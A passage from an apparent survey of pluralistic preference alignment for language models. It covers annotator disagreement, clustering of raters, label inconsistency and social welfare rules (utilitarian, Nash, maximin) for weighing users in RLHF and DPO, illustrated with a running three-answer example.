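No question format will reveal a preference about a reply that nobody sees. If the reference policy never wrote about the Pell Grant, ranker 2 would never get to choose answer B, and the data would not show what she most wants.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and chose among four replies: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced reply and one default reply from a Llama model. The main dimensions ran from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell on each side of both. The researchers also sampled English replies from 21 language models, and almost all were secular and self-expressive.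 On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled replies contained a traditional one.

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is one of the most useful datasets for studying disagreement. It covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Hidden Consensus*), and its conversations deal with values. But its replies come from 21 models that mostly express the same outlook. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO and three other training methods did poorly at learning preferences along either value dimension from these replies. All four did better when the researchers replaced them with sets of four replies from a single model told to represent diverse values. That instruction raised the share of sets containing a traditional reply from 15% to 60%.

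They used the same technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of about 2,582 sets of replies, and 44% of the judgments come with a written explanation. The overlap allows a rough estimate of how a population splits on one prompt. If 20% of people hold a minority view, there is an 11% chance that none of ten judges holds it.

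A dataset that is good for finding disagreement may be poor for fitting a pooled reward. Using deliberately contrasting replies changes the mix of comparisons, which can change which answer has the highest Borda score. Such replies could also make people look more divided than they would be about a chatbot's usual replies.

### Identities, groups and clusters

The simplest way to find out who disagrees is to record who made each comparison. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that an arbitrary ID number is enough, and whoever collects the labels usually already has one. Some developers have started publishing this information. The HelpSteer2 dataset originally gave only the average of five people's scores, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that an update includes the individual scores.

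With IDs, developers have to decide whether to ask many people a few questions each or a few people many. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a preference model's average error on the training data can be from its average error in the whole population. With *m* people and *n* labels from each, the bound for large *m* is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

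where *V*<sub>within</sub> measures how much the error varies from one label to another for the same person, *V*<sub>between</sub> measures how much the average error varies between people, and *g* depends on the desired confidence. More labels per person shrink only the first term. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is smallest when each person gives just one. Yet one binary label per person is exactly the situation in which nobody can recover the types. The bound is about estimating an average over the population, whereas finding types requires seeing how one person's answers fit together. Developers who want both need many people and at least a few linked answers from each.

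Using *demographic groups* gets around the shortage of labels by pooling labels from everyone with the same nationality, age or income. But people in the same group disagree. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about privileges for Bumiputera, the ethnic Malay and indigenous majority. Nationally, 49% supported keeping the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment, while 73% of Malay respondents supported keeping them. A developer who treated young Malays as one ranker would be wrong about more than a quarter of them. Fitting one reward to each group repeats the problem of pooled training within the group, and dissenters are even harder to notice because their group appears to have been represented.

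Developers can also infer the groups from the choices themselves. Chidambaram and colleagues use *expectation–maximization*, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing which cluster each person belongs to and refitting the clusters. They train *K* policies, one per cluster. Let η<sub>k</sub> be the estimated share of people in cluster *k*, and let *P*<sub>k</sub>(*c*<sub>ij</sub>) be the probability, under that cluster's policy, of person *i*'s *j*-th choice. The E-step computes the probability that person *i* belongs to cluster *k*:

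$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}.$$

The M-step sets each η<sub>k</sub> to the average of γ<sub>ik</sub> over all people. It then retrains each policy *k* with DPO, weighting person *i*'s comparisons by γ<sub>ik</sub>. Someone who is 90% likely to be in cluster 1 mostly influences policy 1 and has a little influence on the others.

Suppose, for example, that 80 people are like ranker 1 and 20 are like ranker 2. Each sees three prompts with a choice between a reply like A and a reply like B, and always picks her favorite. The two clusters start at equal size, with policies that favor the A-like reply with probability 70% and 30%. In the first E-step, someone who picked the A-like reply all three times belongs to cluster 1 with probability 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%. After the M-step, cluster 1 has a 76% share and favors the A-like reply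 with probability 98%, while cluster 2's probability has dropped to 24%. The next E-step puts everyone in the right cluster with more than 99% probability.

If each person instead gets only one prompt, the E-step puts those who picked the A-like reply in cluster 1 with probability 70%, and the others with probability 30%. The M-step then gives cluster shares of 62% and 38%, with probabilities of 90% and 63% for the A-like reply. These numbers reproduce the overall 80% exactly, so the next E-step changes nothing and the algorithm stops. Both clusters favor A, so neither matches ranker 2. A different starting guess would have led to a different answer that fits equally well.

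Even with plenty of labels, the starting point matters. If the *K* policies begin as identical copies, every γ<sub>ik</sub> is 1/*K* and the policies stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a rough grouping by another clustering method and acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this choice. Somebody also has to choose *K*, because too few clusters can put a small group inside a larger one and pool its labels again, while too many leave each policy with less data to learn from. In the personality simulation, the validation procedure suggested four clusters although the researchers had built in three types.

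Their other experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people who answered 32 questions each. Averaged over the four countries, clustering predicted preferences correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a single pooled policy and 74.0% for separate policies trained with each person's country known. The clustered policies separated preferred from rejected answers by wider margins. On the sampled questions, the countries evidently differ less from each other than their citizens differ among themselves. The simulation may exaggerate this because it drew every answer at random from the country's percentages, so no simulated person had a consistent outlook.

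### Checking whether a disagreement is real

All of these methods assume that a label expresses a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that some, when asked again months later, give answers almost unrelated to their first. Other people form a view on the spot, depending on what the wording brings to mind. Others have a firm view but understand "helpful" differently from the developers.

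PRISM happens to contain exchanges that the same person scored more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent scores of exactly repeated exchanges by probable cause, attributing 57% to having no opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. These proportions are weak evidence because the researchers judged the cause partly from the content, so an inconsistent score for a greeting would count as "no opinion" almost by definition.

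They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Their headline figure, that 36% of ratings of similar prompts were inconsistent, includes pairs in which one prompt really was worse. For pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% more than 30. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

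When Ghafouri and colleagues discarded inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, because those raters tended to see less harm. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data. It is also a reason to be cautious about filtering. Someone who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people with severe views, and removing the others could remove a group that disagrees. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

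Repeating some questions is still worth the expense because it helps distinguish firm disagreement from noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset, and varying the wording and the order of the replies. A person who picks A over C in three-quarters of her repeats may have a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. Repetition can't detect a person who consistently misreads the question, so developers would also have to ask some people what they thought they were judging. *Diverging Preferences* attributed only a minority of disagreements to errors, but even an error-free label can reflect an opinion that the annotator wouldn't hold a week later.

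Some disagreements exist only because people have to pick a winner. Suppose both rankers in the three-answer case accept any answer worth at least 0.5 to them. If they can mark each answer as acceptable or not, A gets 80% approval, B gets 20% and C gets 100%. Forced choices put A ahead of C and hide that everyone accepts C. An "either is fine" button would show much the same thing, and would also identify people who have no preference. However, the result depends on the threshold people use, and if both rankers required at least 0.7, neither would accept C.

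Chua and colleagues tried this format with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts about local issues. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by at least two participants. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different replies are valid from different cultural viewpoints, and some of the participants' written reasons support that interpretation. The 79% figure adds little support, because participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The study does show that people often accept several replies when the format lets them, which a forced choice would not reveal.

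### Whom to ask next

Linked answers, repeated questions and larger sets of replies all use up a labeling budget, so it helps to be selective about which question to ask next and whom to ask. In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose both the question and the people in rounds. They train a language model to predict a person's next survey answer from earlier ones, then ask the question whose answers they estimate would most reduce the model's uncertainty about other questions, totaled over the whole population. To decide whom to ask, they train a network on a graph that links people to their demographic traits and past answers. They group similar people into clusters, question the person at the center of each, and use the network to predict everyone else's answers.

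The method was tested on three opinion datasets. On one of them, a large US election survey called CES, questioning 10% of respondents per round improved predictions of the population's answers by more than 12% relative to other methods. The design is weaker at finding minorities, because the person at the center of a cluster is its most typical member, and the method's guess about an unusual member is likely to be based on people she disagrees with. Summing uncertainty over everyone also favors questions that are informative about large groups.

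An overlapping team dealt with the second weakness in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In their setting, a language model guesses every person's preferences from a profile, and human labels replace a limited number of the guesses. The model guesses some people's preferences worse than others', so the question is who should get the human labels. Let *U*<sub>i</sub> be one minus the average squared error in person *i*'s labels. The method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), repeatedly buys the label with the largest estimated gain, which is approximately

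$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\; (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}.$$

Here *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the squared error that a human label for comparison *j* would probably remove, estimated with the help of three other language models. *M* is the number of comparisons per person. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> lets developers favor a chosen group, and ε is a constant set to 0.5. When ρ = 1, the last factor disappears and only the average matters. At ρ = −5, the same improvement counts about 59% more for someone whose *U*<sub>i</sub> is 0.75 than for someone at 0.85.

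With human labels for 20% of comparisons, ρ = −5 and double weight for a randomly chosen tenth of the people, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average prediction quality between a policy trained only on the model's guesses and one trained only on true labels. The best competing method closed 50% to 59%. The gap was small, so WAPA's lead over that method in average quality was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. For the worst-predicted tenth of people, the lead was 0.7 to 1.3 points.

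The weights strongly affected who got labels. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of the chosen group, a tenth of the people, gave it more than a third of the budget and improved the accuracy of its labels by 9 to 10 points. But the weights made little difference after training. Across four settings, no measure of prediction quality for the people in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points. The people in the training experiments were synthetic personas, and the "human" labels came from an existing dataset, so the simulation leaves out tired, inconsistent or indifferent respondents.

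## Choosing how to weigh one ranker against another

Suppose the developers in the three-answer case have established that 80% of their customers order the answers like ranker 1 and 20% like ranker 2. They still have to decide how much of ranker 1's satisfaction to give up for ranker 2's. Write *U*<sub>i</sub>(π) for ranker *i*'s expected utility under the policy π, and *w*<sub>i</sub> for her weight, with all the weights summing to one. Three rules for making the decision are

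$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i\,U_i(\pi), \qquad \max_\pi\, \min_i\, U_i(\pi), \qquad \max_\pi \prod_i U_i(\pi)^{w_i}.$$

The *utilitarian rule*, on the left, picks the policy with the highest weighted average utility. The *maximin rule*, in the middle, picks the policy whose worst-off ranker does best, and it has no weights. The product on the right is *Nash welfare*. Taking logarithms turns it into the weighted sum of log *U*<sub>i</sub>, which has the same maximum. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and no KL penalty, the rules give these results:

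| Rule | Policy | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Nash welfare | Half A, half C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Maximin | Always C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The last column shows how protecting ranker 2 lowers the weighted average. The average falls by 0.10 under Nash welfare, which raises her from 0 to 0.3, and by 0.20 under maximin, which raises her to 0.6. With equal weights, all three rules would give C. In this example, the rules give different results only because ranker 1 counts for more than ranker 2, so the choice of weights matters at least as much as the choice of rule.

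### Arguments for and against each rule

The classic argument for adding up utilities comes from John Harsanyi's 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use it to justify averaging people's utilities in RLHF. The argument assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility and that whoever decides for the group ranks them by the expected value of some score. It also assumes that the score is the same for any two gambles between which everyone is indifferent, so it depends only on people's utilities. An even gamble between two policies then gives each person the midpoint of her two utilities and must give the group the midpoint of its two scores. Only a weighted sum of utilities always meets both conditions. If the rule treats people alike, everyone has the same weight,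 so 80 customers with ranker 1's utilities and 20 with ranker 2's give the two rankers weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group need not rank gambles in this way. With one person of each type, always answering A and tossing a fair coin between A and B both give an average expected utility of 0.5, yet many people would call the coin toss fairer because it gives ranker 2 a chance. The theorem also needs utilities that describe attitudes to gambles. If ranker 1 gives C a utility of 0.6, she should be indifferent between C for certain and a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of B. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels record choices between definite replies, so their utilities don't strictly fit the theorem. A simpler objection, and the one most relevant to ranker 2, is that she gets nothing at a share of 20% and would still get nothing at 39%.

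In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Harsanyi had used a similar device to support averaging, since someone with an equal chance of being any of the customers would choose A for its expected utility of 0.8. Rawls denies that people should rely on probabilities here, because the choice binds them for life and some positions might be intolerable. He argues that they would follow maximin, making the worst position as good as possible. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Amartya Sen gives a different reason to prioritize the worse-off. He considers a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else does. Maximizing the sum of utilities would give her less income because she gets less utility from it, even though she is already worse off. Sen proposes an axiom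 that requires giving her more income than the other person, and rules other than maximin can satisfy it.

Maximin ignores how many people gain or lose, which was one of Harsanyi's complaints about Rawls. If only one customer in a thousand were like ranker 2, the rule would still choose C, and 999 people would each lose 0.4 so that one could gain 0.6. The rule also breaks down when no answer can please someone. If a third ranker got 0.1 from every answer, she would be the worst-off whether the policy always answered C or answered A 80% of the time, so maximin would rank the two policies equally. Sen's remedy, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person. Finally, Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society and for goods such as income and opportunity, not for small decisions, so his work gives only limited support for applying it to chatbot replies.

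John Nash derived the product in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two people can obtain any point in a convex set of utilities if they agree on it, and each gets a fixed fallback if they don't. Nash required an outcome that neither person could improve on without making the other worse off, that treats the two alike when their positions are symmetric, that doesn't depend on the units of either person's utility, and that doesn't change when options they didn't choose are removed. Only maximizing the product of their gains over the fallback satisfies all four conditions. The weights come from counting people. If each of the 100 customers has an exponent of 1, the product is *U*₁<sup>80</sup>*U*₂<sup>20</sup>, which is largest at the same point as *U*₁<sup>0.8</sup>*U*₂<sup>0.2</sup>.

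Because of the logarithm, only percentage changes in utility matter. From half A and half C, moving one percentage point of probability from A to C lowers ranker 1's utility by 0.5% and raises ranker 2's by 2%. Multiplying by the weights makes both changes 0.4%, so moving further gains nothing. In the three-answer case, ranker 2's utility under Nash welfare is 1.5 times her share of the population until that share reaches 40%, where the policy becomes C. This is less abrupt than the utilitarian rule, which gives her nothing until 40%, but she still gets almost nothing if she is rare, only 0.015 at a share of 1%.

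The product also depends heavily on the fallback, which the table set at zero. If the fallback is instead the reference policy, worth 0.533 to each ranker, maximizing Nash welfare means giving A only 6% of the time and C 94%, with utilities of about (0.62, 0.57). Sen objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a fallback can also be unjust. Workers who would otherwise starve may agree to terrible wages, but those wages aren't fair just because bargaining would produce them.

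### A single formula for all three rules

All three rules are special cases of one formula, a weighted power mean:

$$W_\rho(\pi) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, U_i(\pi)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1.$$

At ρ = 1 this is the weighted average. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as ρ goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest utility. Ding and colleagues used an equivalent family to decide whose labels to buy, and the same ρ can be set when choosing a policy. In the three-answer case with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy for any finite ρ below 1 mixes A and C so that *U*₁/*U*₂ = (8/3)<sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup>.

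| ρ | Share of answer A | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 0 (Nash) | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 28% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| −5 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| −∞ (maximin) | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The weights matter less as ρ falls. Ding and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently negative ρ, their formula selects exactly the maximin allocation of labels for any positive weights, provided that there is only one such allocation. Their setting has only finitely many allocations, whereas a policy's probabilities vary continuously, so a policy only gets closer to C as ρ falls.

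A value of ρ such as −1 is easier to interpret as a trade-off. Suppose two people have equal weight and one has twice the utility of the other. For small changes, the formula allows the better-off person to lose up to 2<sup>1−ρ</sup> units for each unit the worse-off person gains. That limit is 1 unit under the utilitarian rule, 2 under Nash welfare, 4 at ρ = −1 and 64 at ρ = −5. Someone who finds 64 absurd has a reason to reject maximin, which allows any loss that leaves the better-off person ahead.

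### Comparing utilities between people

So far we have assumed that a utility of 1 means the same for both rankers. Suppose we multiply ranker 2's utilities by three, so that B is worth 3 to her and C is worth 1.8. She still ranks the answers in the same order and makes the same choices between gambles.

| Rule | Original utilities | Ranker 2's utilities tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Always A | Always C |
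| Nash welfare | Half A, half C | Half A, half C |
| Maximin | Always C | 6/11 A, 5/11 C |

The utilitarian choice changes from A to C because C's weighted average is now 0.84, against 0.80 for A. Always choosing C would now give ranker 2 a utility of 1.8 and ranker 1 only 0.6, so the maximin policy chooses A more often, until both have an expected utility of 0.82. On her original scale, ranker 2's utility falls from 0.6 to 0.27. If rankers reported their own utilities, ranker 2 would want to exaggerate hers under the utilitarian rule and understate them under maximin.

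Tripling *U*₂ multiplies every policy's product by the same number, so the Nash welfare choice doesn't change. If 1 is instead added to each of ranker 2's original utilities, both Nash welfare and maximin switch to the policy that always answers A, while the utilitarian choice stays the same. Each rule therefore requires information that comparisons alone don't supply. The utilitarian rule requires a common unit, Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each ranker, and maximin requires a way to tell who is worse off.

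Developers usually settle these questions by *normalizing* utilities, or putting them on a standard scale. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy and that everyone gives one particular reply, the "outside option", a utility of zero. If ranker 2 differs from ranker 1 only in reading the replies more carefully, so that her choice sharpness β is three times ranker 1's, this method will fit utilities for her that are three times too large, producing the tripled column above even though her need is no greater.

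The three-answer case uses another common scale, on which each person's least favorite answer is worth 0 and their favorite is worth 1. This scale gives everyone the same range, even someone who barely cares about the outcome. It also makes the result depend on answers that nobody would choose. With equal weights, the utilitarian rule gives C. Now add an answer D that ranker 2 detests, worth −1 to her on the old scale and 0.5 to ranker 1. Rescaling ranker 2's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives her 0.5 for A, 0.8 for C and 1 for B. The average is now 0.75 for A and 0.70 for C, so the rule gives A, even though neither ranker would choose D. Giving everyone's rewards the same variance over a sample of replies has much the same problem, because the result depends on which replies are in the sample.

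*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) avoids utilities and scores a reply on each objective by how often it would beat a reply from another policy. Win rates need no further scaling and are easy to explain, but they don't measure how much anyone prefers one reply to another. If rankers choose without noise, A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1), and C scores (0.5, 0.5) because each ranker prefers it to one of the other two answers. A coin toss between A and B then has the same expected score as C, so the scores no longer show the advantage of the compromise.

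None of these scales follows from the data. A developer can at least try several and see whether the choice of policy changes. It would also help to ask customers more questions, such as what they would do if the chatbot never mentioned the grant.

### Tracing the frontier before choosing

Before they commit to a rule, developers can train policies at several points along the frontier, measure each ranker's reward under each policy, and decide which trade-off they can defend. In most of the research, the conflicting rewards represent aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but developers can apply the same methods to rewards that come from different people.

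The usual approach is to sweep the weights, training one policy for each set of weights on the reward *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, adapted DPO for this purpose and called the result MODPO. With two rankers, it first learns a reward *r*₁ for ranker 1, then trains the policy on ranker 2's comparisons by minimizing the average of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{w_2}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]-\frac{w_1}{w_2}\big[r_1(y_w)-r_1(y_l)\big]\right).$$

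The first bracket comes from ordinary DPO, and the second accounts for ranker 1. If ranker 1 much prefers the reply that ranker 2 rejected, the second bracket is negative, and subtracting it makes the whole expression inside σ larger even before the policy changes. Making ranker 2's favorite more likely then reduces the loss less. In theory, this method gives the same result as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, and Zhou and colleagues report that it used about a third of the computation.

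*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that each new set of weights still requires another training run. It also warns that a weight of exactly zero may make the policy miss an improvement that would leave nobody worse off. If two replies are equally good for ranker 1 and ranker 2 has zero weight, nothing favors the reply that ranker 2 prefers.

A sweep can also miss most of the frontier, even though Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the attainable set is convex even for policies that act over many steps, where researchers had long believed that its shape was irregular. They also explain that sweeps still do poorly because almost all weights lead to a corner of the set. In the three-answer case, a weight above 0.6 on ranker 1 gives A, one between 0.4 and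 0.6 gives C, and one below 0.4 gives B. The policy of half A and half C is optimal only at exactly 0.6, where every other mixture of A and C is equally good and training might return any of them.

Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a strongly concave function of the policy's probabilities to the reward, so each set of weights has exactly one best policy. A strong enough KL penalty has the same effect. At λ = 0.1, raising ranker 1's weight from 0.55 to 0.60 to 0.65 changes the share of answer A from 33% to 47% to 60%. At λ = 0.01, the same weights give about 1%, 50% and 99%, so a slight error in the weight moves the policy from one end of the edge to the other. Eleven evenly spaced weights between 0 and 1 would then produce only five noticeably different policies. *SURF* (2026) instead adjusts the weights so that the resulting policies are evenly spaced along the frontier.

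*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes the stronger claim that fixed weights cannot reach parts of the frontier that curve inward. This is consistent with the proof of convexity, which covers all possible policies, because the policies that a particular network reaches in training may form a set that is not convex. Developers willing to randomize can fill in an inward curve by training the policies on either side of it and choosing one at random for each conversation.

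But they may not want to randomize. Suppose C were worth only 0.45 to each ranker. A coin toss between A and B would give each of them 0.5 in expectation, so C would no longer be on the frontier. If every customer must get the same answer, C is still the only one that leaves nobody with zero. No weights would select it, because A or B always has a weighted average of at least 0.5. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies in this way whenever the policies are deterministic.

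They recommend *Tchebycheff scalarization*, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_\pi\, \max_i\; w_i\,\big(U_i^{*} - U_i(\pi)\big),$$

where *U*<sub>i</sub>\* is the most that ranker *i* could get from any policy. In the original case, weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on ranker 1 give A 35%, 55% and 76% of the time, so the policy moves steadily along the edge. The weights now have a different meaning, though. A weight of 0.8 here doesn't mean that ranker 1 counts for 80% of an average, and someone who reads it that way will misjudge what the policy favors.

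One can also trace the frontier by maximizing one ranker's reward subject to a minimum for the other. Agnihotri and colleagues' method maximizes the win rate on a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the win rate on every other objective above a chosen threshold. During training, the weight on each of these other objectives rises when its win rate is below the threshold and falls when its win rate is above it. Because estimates from limited data can be too optimistic, the method applies the threshold to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the win rate. In the three-answer case, with utilities in place of win rates, maximizing ranker 1's utility while requiring at least 0.3 for ranker 2 gives half A and half C. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 in equal steps yields evenly spaced policies from A to C.

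Agnihotri and colleagues argue that thresholds are also easier to understand than weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. That seems right when the threshold is a win rate, since it is easy to understand a requirement that ranker 2 prefer the new policy's replies half the time. Their evidence against weighted sums is weaker. In a toy problem with known rewards, DPO trained on a weighted reward missed large parts of the frontier, while a constrained method that used the true rewards came close to it. But in the first version of the problem, the two rewards depend on the action *y* through √*y* − *y* and −*y*², and varying the weight between them moves the best *y* from 0 to 0.25, which is the whole frontier. Weighted sums could therefore have reached all of it, so DPO must have missed parts because of training at too few weights or errors in the fit.

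Once developers know the frontier, they can express any of the three rules as a set of weights. At a Nash optimum, ranker *i*'s effective weight is proportional to *w*<sub>i</sub>/*U*<sub>i</sub>. For half A and half C, the weights are in the ratio 0.8/0.8 to 0.2/0.3, or 60% and 40%. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a maximin policy also maximizes a weighted average of utilities, under the weights that make the highest attainable average as low as possible. Here, any weights between 40% and 60% do so. The right weights are hard to set in practice because they depend on utilities that change during training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried nonlinear objectives of this kind in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that using observed returns in place of value estimates made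 the training signal too noisy to control.

### Who sets the weights

Pooled training leaves the weights to whoever recruits the labelers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and screened applicants partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers'. If the researchers had shared ranker 1's preferences, an applicant with ranker 2's preferences would have been less likely to get the job. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its labelers don't represent everyone who uses the model or is affected by it. Recruitment can decide the outcome even under an explicit rule. If the company in the three-answer case had used its labeler shares as utilitarian weights and recruited 55% of its labelers from ranker 1's group instead of 80%, it would have chosen C.

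Later steps change the weights again. Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues note. This is a standard way to reduce noise, but it also reduces ranker 2's influence. With one labeler drawn at random from the 80/20 population, her preference is recorded 20% of the time. With three labelers this falls to 10%, and with five to 6%.

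Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward also discounts people who feel strongly. Aouad and colleagues prove that the direction of a pooled linear reward is a weighted average of people's own reward weights when the feature differences between replies follow a normal distribution. In this average, each person counts in proportion to the average variance of her choices. Someone who picks one side 99% of the time has a variance of 0.01 on that comparison, and someone who picks it 73% of the time has a variance of 0.20. If 70% of people value a reply at 1 more than the alternative and 30% value it at 10 less, people value it 2.3 less on average, but it still wins 51% of the comparisons, and pooled training favors it.

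In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. The practices described above are a good reason to do so. With a voting or welfare rule whose properties are known, developers would at least know how they are settling disagreements, and they could check in advance how extra labels, dishonest answers or a change in the population would affect the result.

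Seth Baum argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers cannot leave the most important decisions to any such theory. They have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, which are all ethical questions. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) presents the problem as political. People will continue to disagree about morality, so the task is to find principles for AI that they can still accept as fair.

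The three-answer case supports Baum's view. Nash's theorem explains why tripling ranker 2's utilities doesn't change which answer has the highest product, but not whether it should. That depends on whether she needs the answer more or only chose more carefully. No theorem determines whether she should count for 20%, because a fifth of the customers are like her, or for more, because she may be unable to afford college without the grant.

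This is still no reason to leave the weights to a recruiter. If the company published the frontier, the rule and the weights, its choice would be just as political, but customers and regulators could see what it had traded away and object. They would also need to ask whom the company had counted. A student who gave up on the chatbot because it never mentioned the grant is no longer a customer, so the 20% doesn't include them.

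## Training for the highest average satisfaction

Pooled training doesn't reliably find the policy with the highest average utility, even when every label is accurate. Suppose that in the three-answer case, ranker 1's type accounts for 55% of both customers and labels, and ranker 2's type accounts for the other 45%. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 55% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 45%. Pooled training therefore favors A, even though C has a higher average utility (0.60, compared with 0.55 for A).

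Noisier choices would have helped, as they did earlier when the choice sharpness β was 1. C still has the highest Borda score at β = 5, and A overtakes it only when β rises above about 5.6.

Pooled training can also favor a compromise over options with higher average satisfaction. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second type reverses these values, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and the medium one has an average of 1. DPO still ranks the medium summary first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons.

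They also checked 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, using rewards estimated from the answers. For 136 questions, the Borda winner depended on how often each option appeared in comparisons. The option with the highest average reward doesn't depend on this frequency, so for each of these questions pooled training would fail to choose it under at least one mix of comparisons.

### Why anonymous labels are not enough

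More anonymous data can't solve the problem in general. In the earlier example, 70% of people value a reply at 1 more than the alternative and 30% value it at 10 less. The reply wins 51% of its comparisons despite its lower average value, but it would also win 51% if everybody valued it at 0.05 more. A method that uses only win rates must treat these two populations alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises under any continuous model of how people choose, given at least two replies and two types of people.

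They also argue for pursuing the average. Since adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change her choices, they require that it not change the group's ordering of replies either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) meets this requirement. Maximin and Nash welfare don't, which is why adding 1 to ranker 2's utilities changed both choices in the previous section.

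This argument depends on missing information and has little to do with fairness. A developer who has a meaningful zero point for each ranker's utility, such as the ranker's utility under the reference policy, has information the proof assumes is missing and can use the other rules. The proof also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, because otherwise their utilities would have no common unit for averaging.

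### Linked labels and labels from every type

A first remedy is to improve DPO's approximation of a mixed population's win rates. Write Δ<sub>u</sub> for the difference between two replies for type *u*, and Δ̄ for its average over types. The true win rate is the average of σ(Δ<sub>u</sub>), which DPO treats as σ(Δ̄). Shirali and colleagues add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

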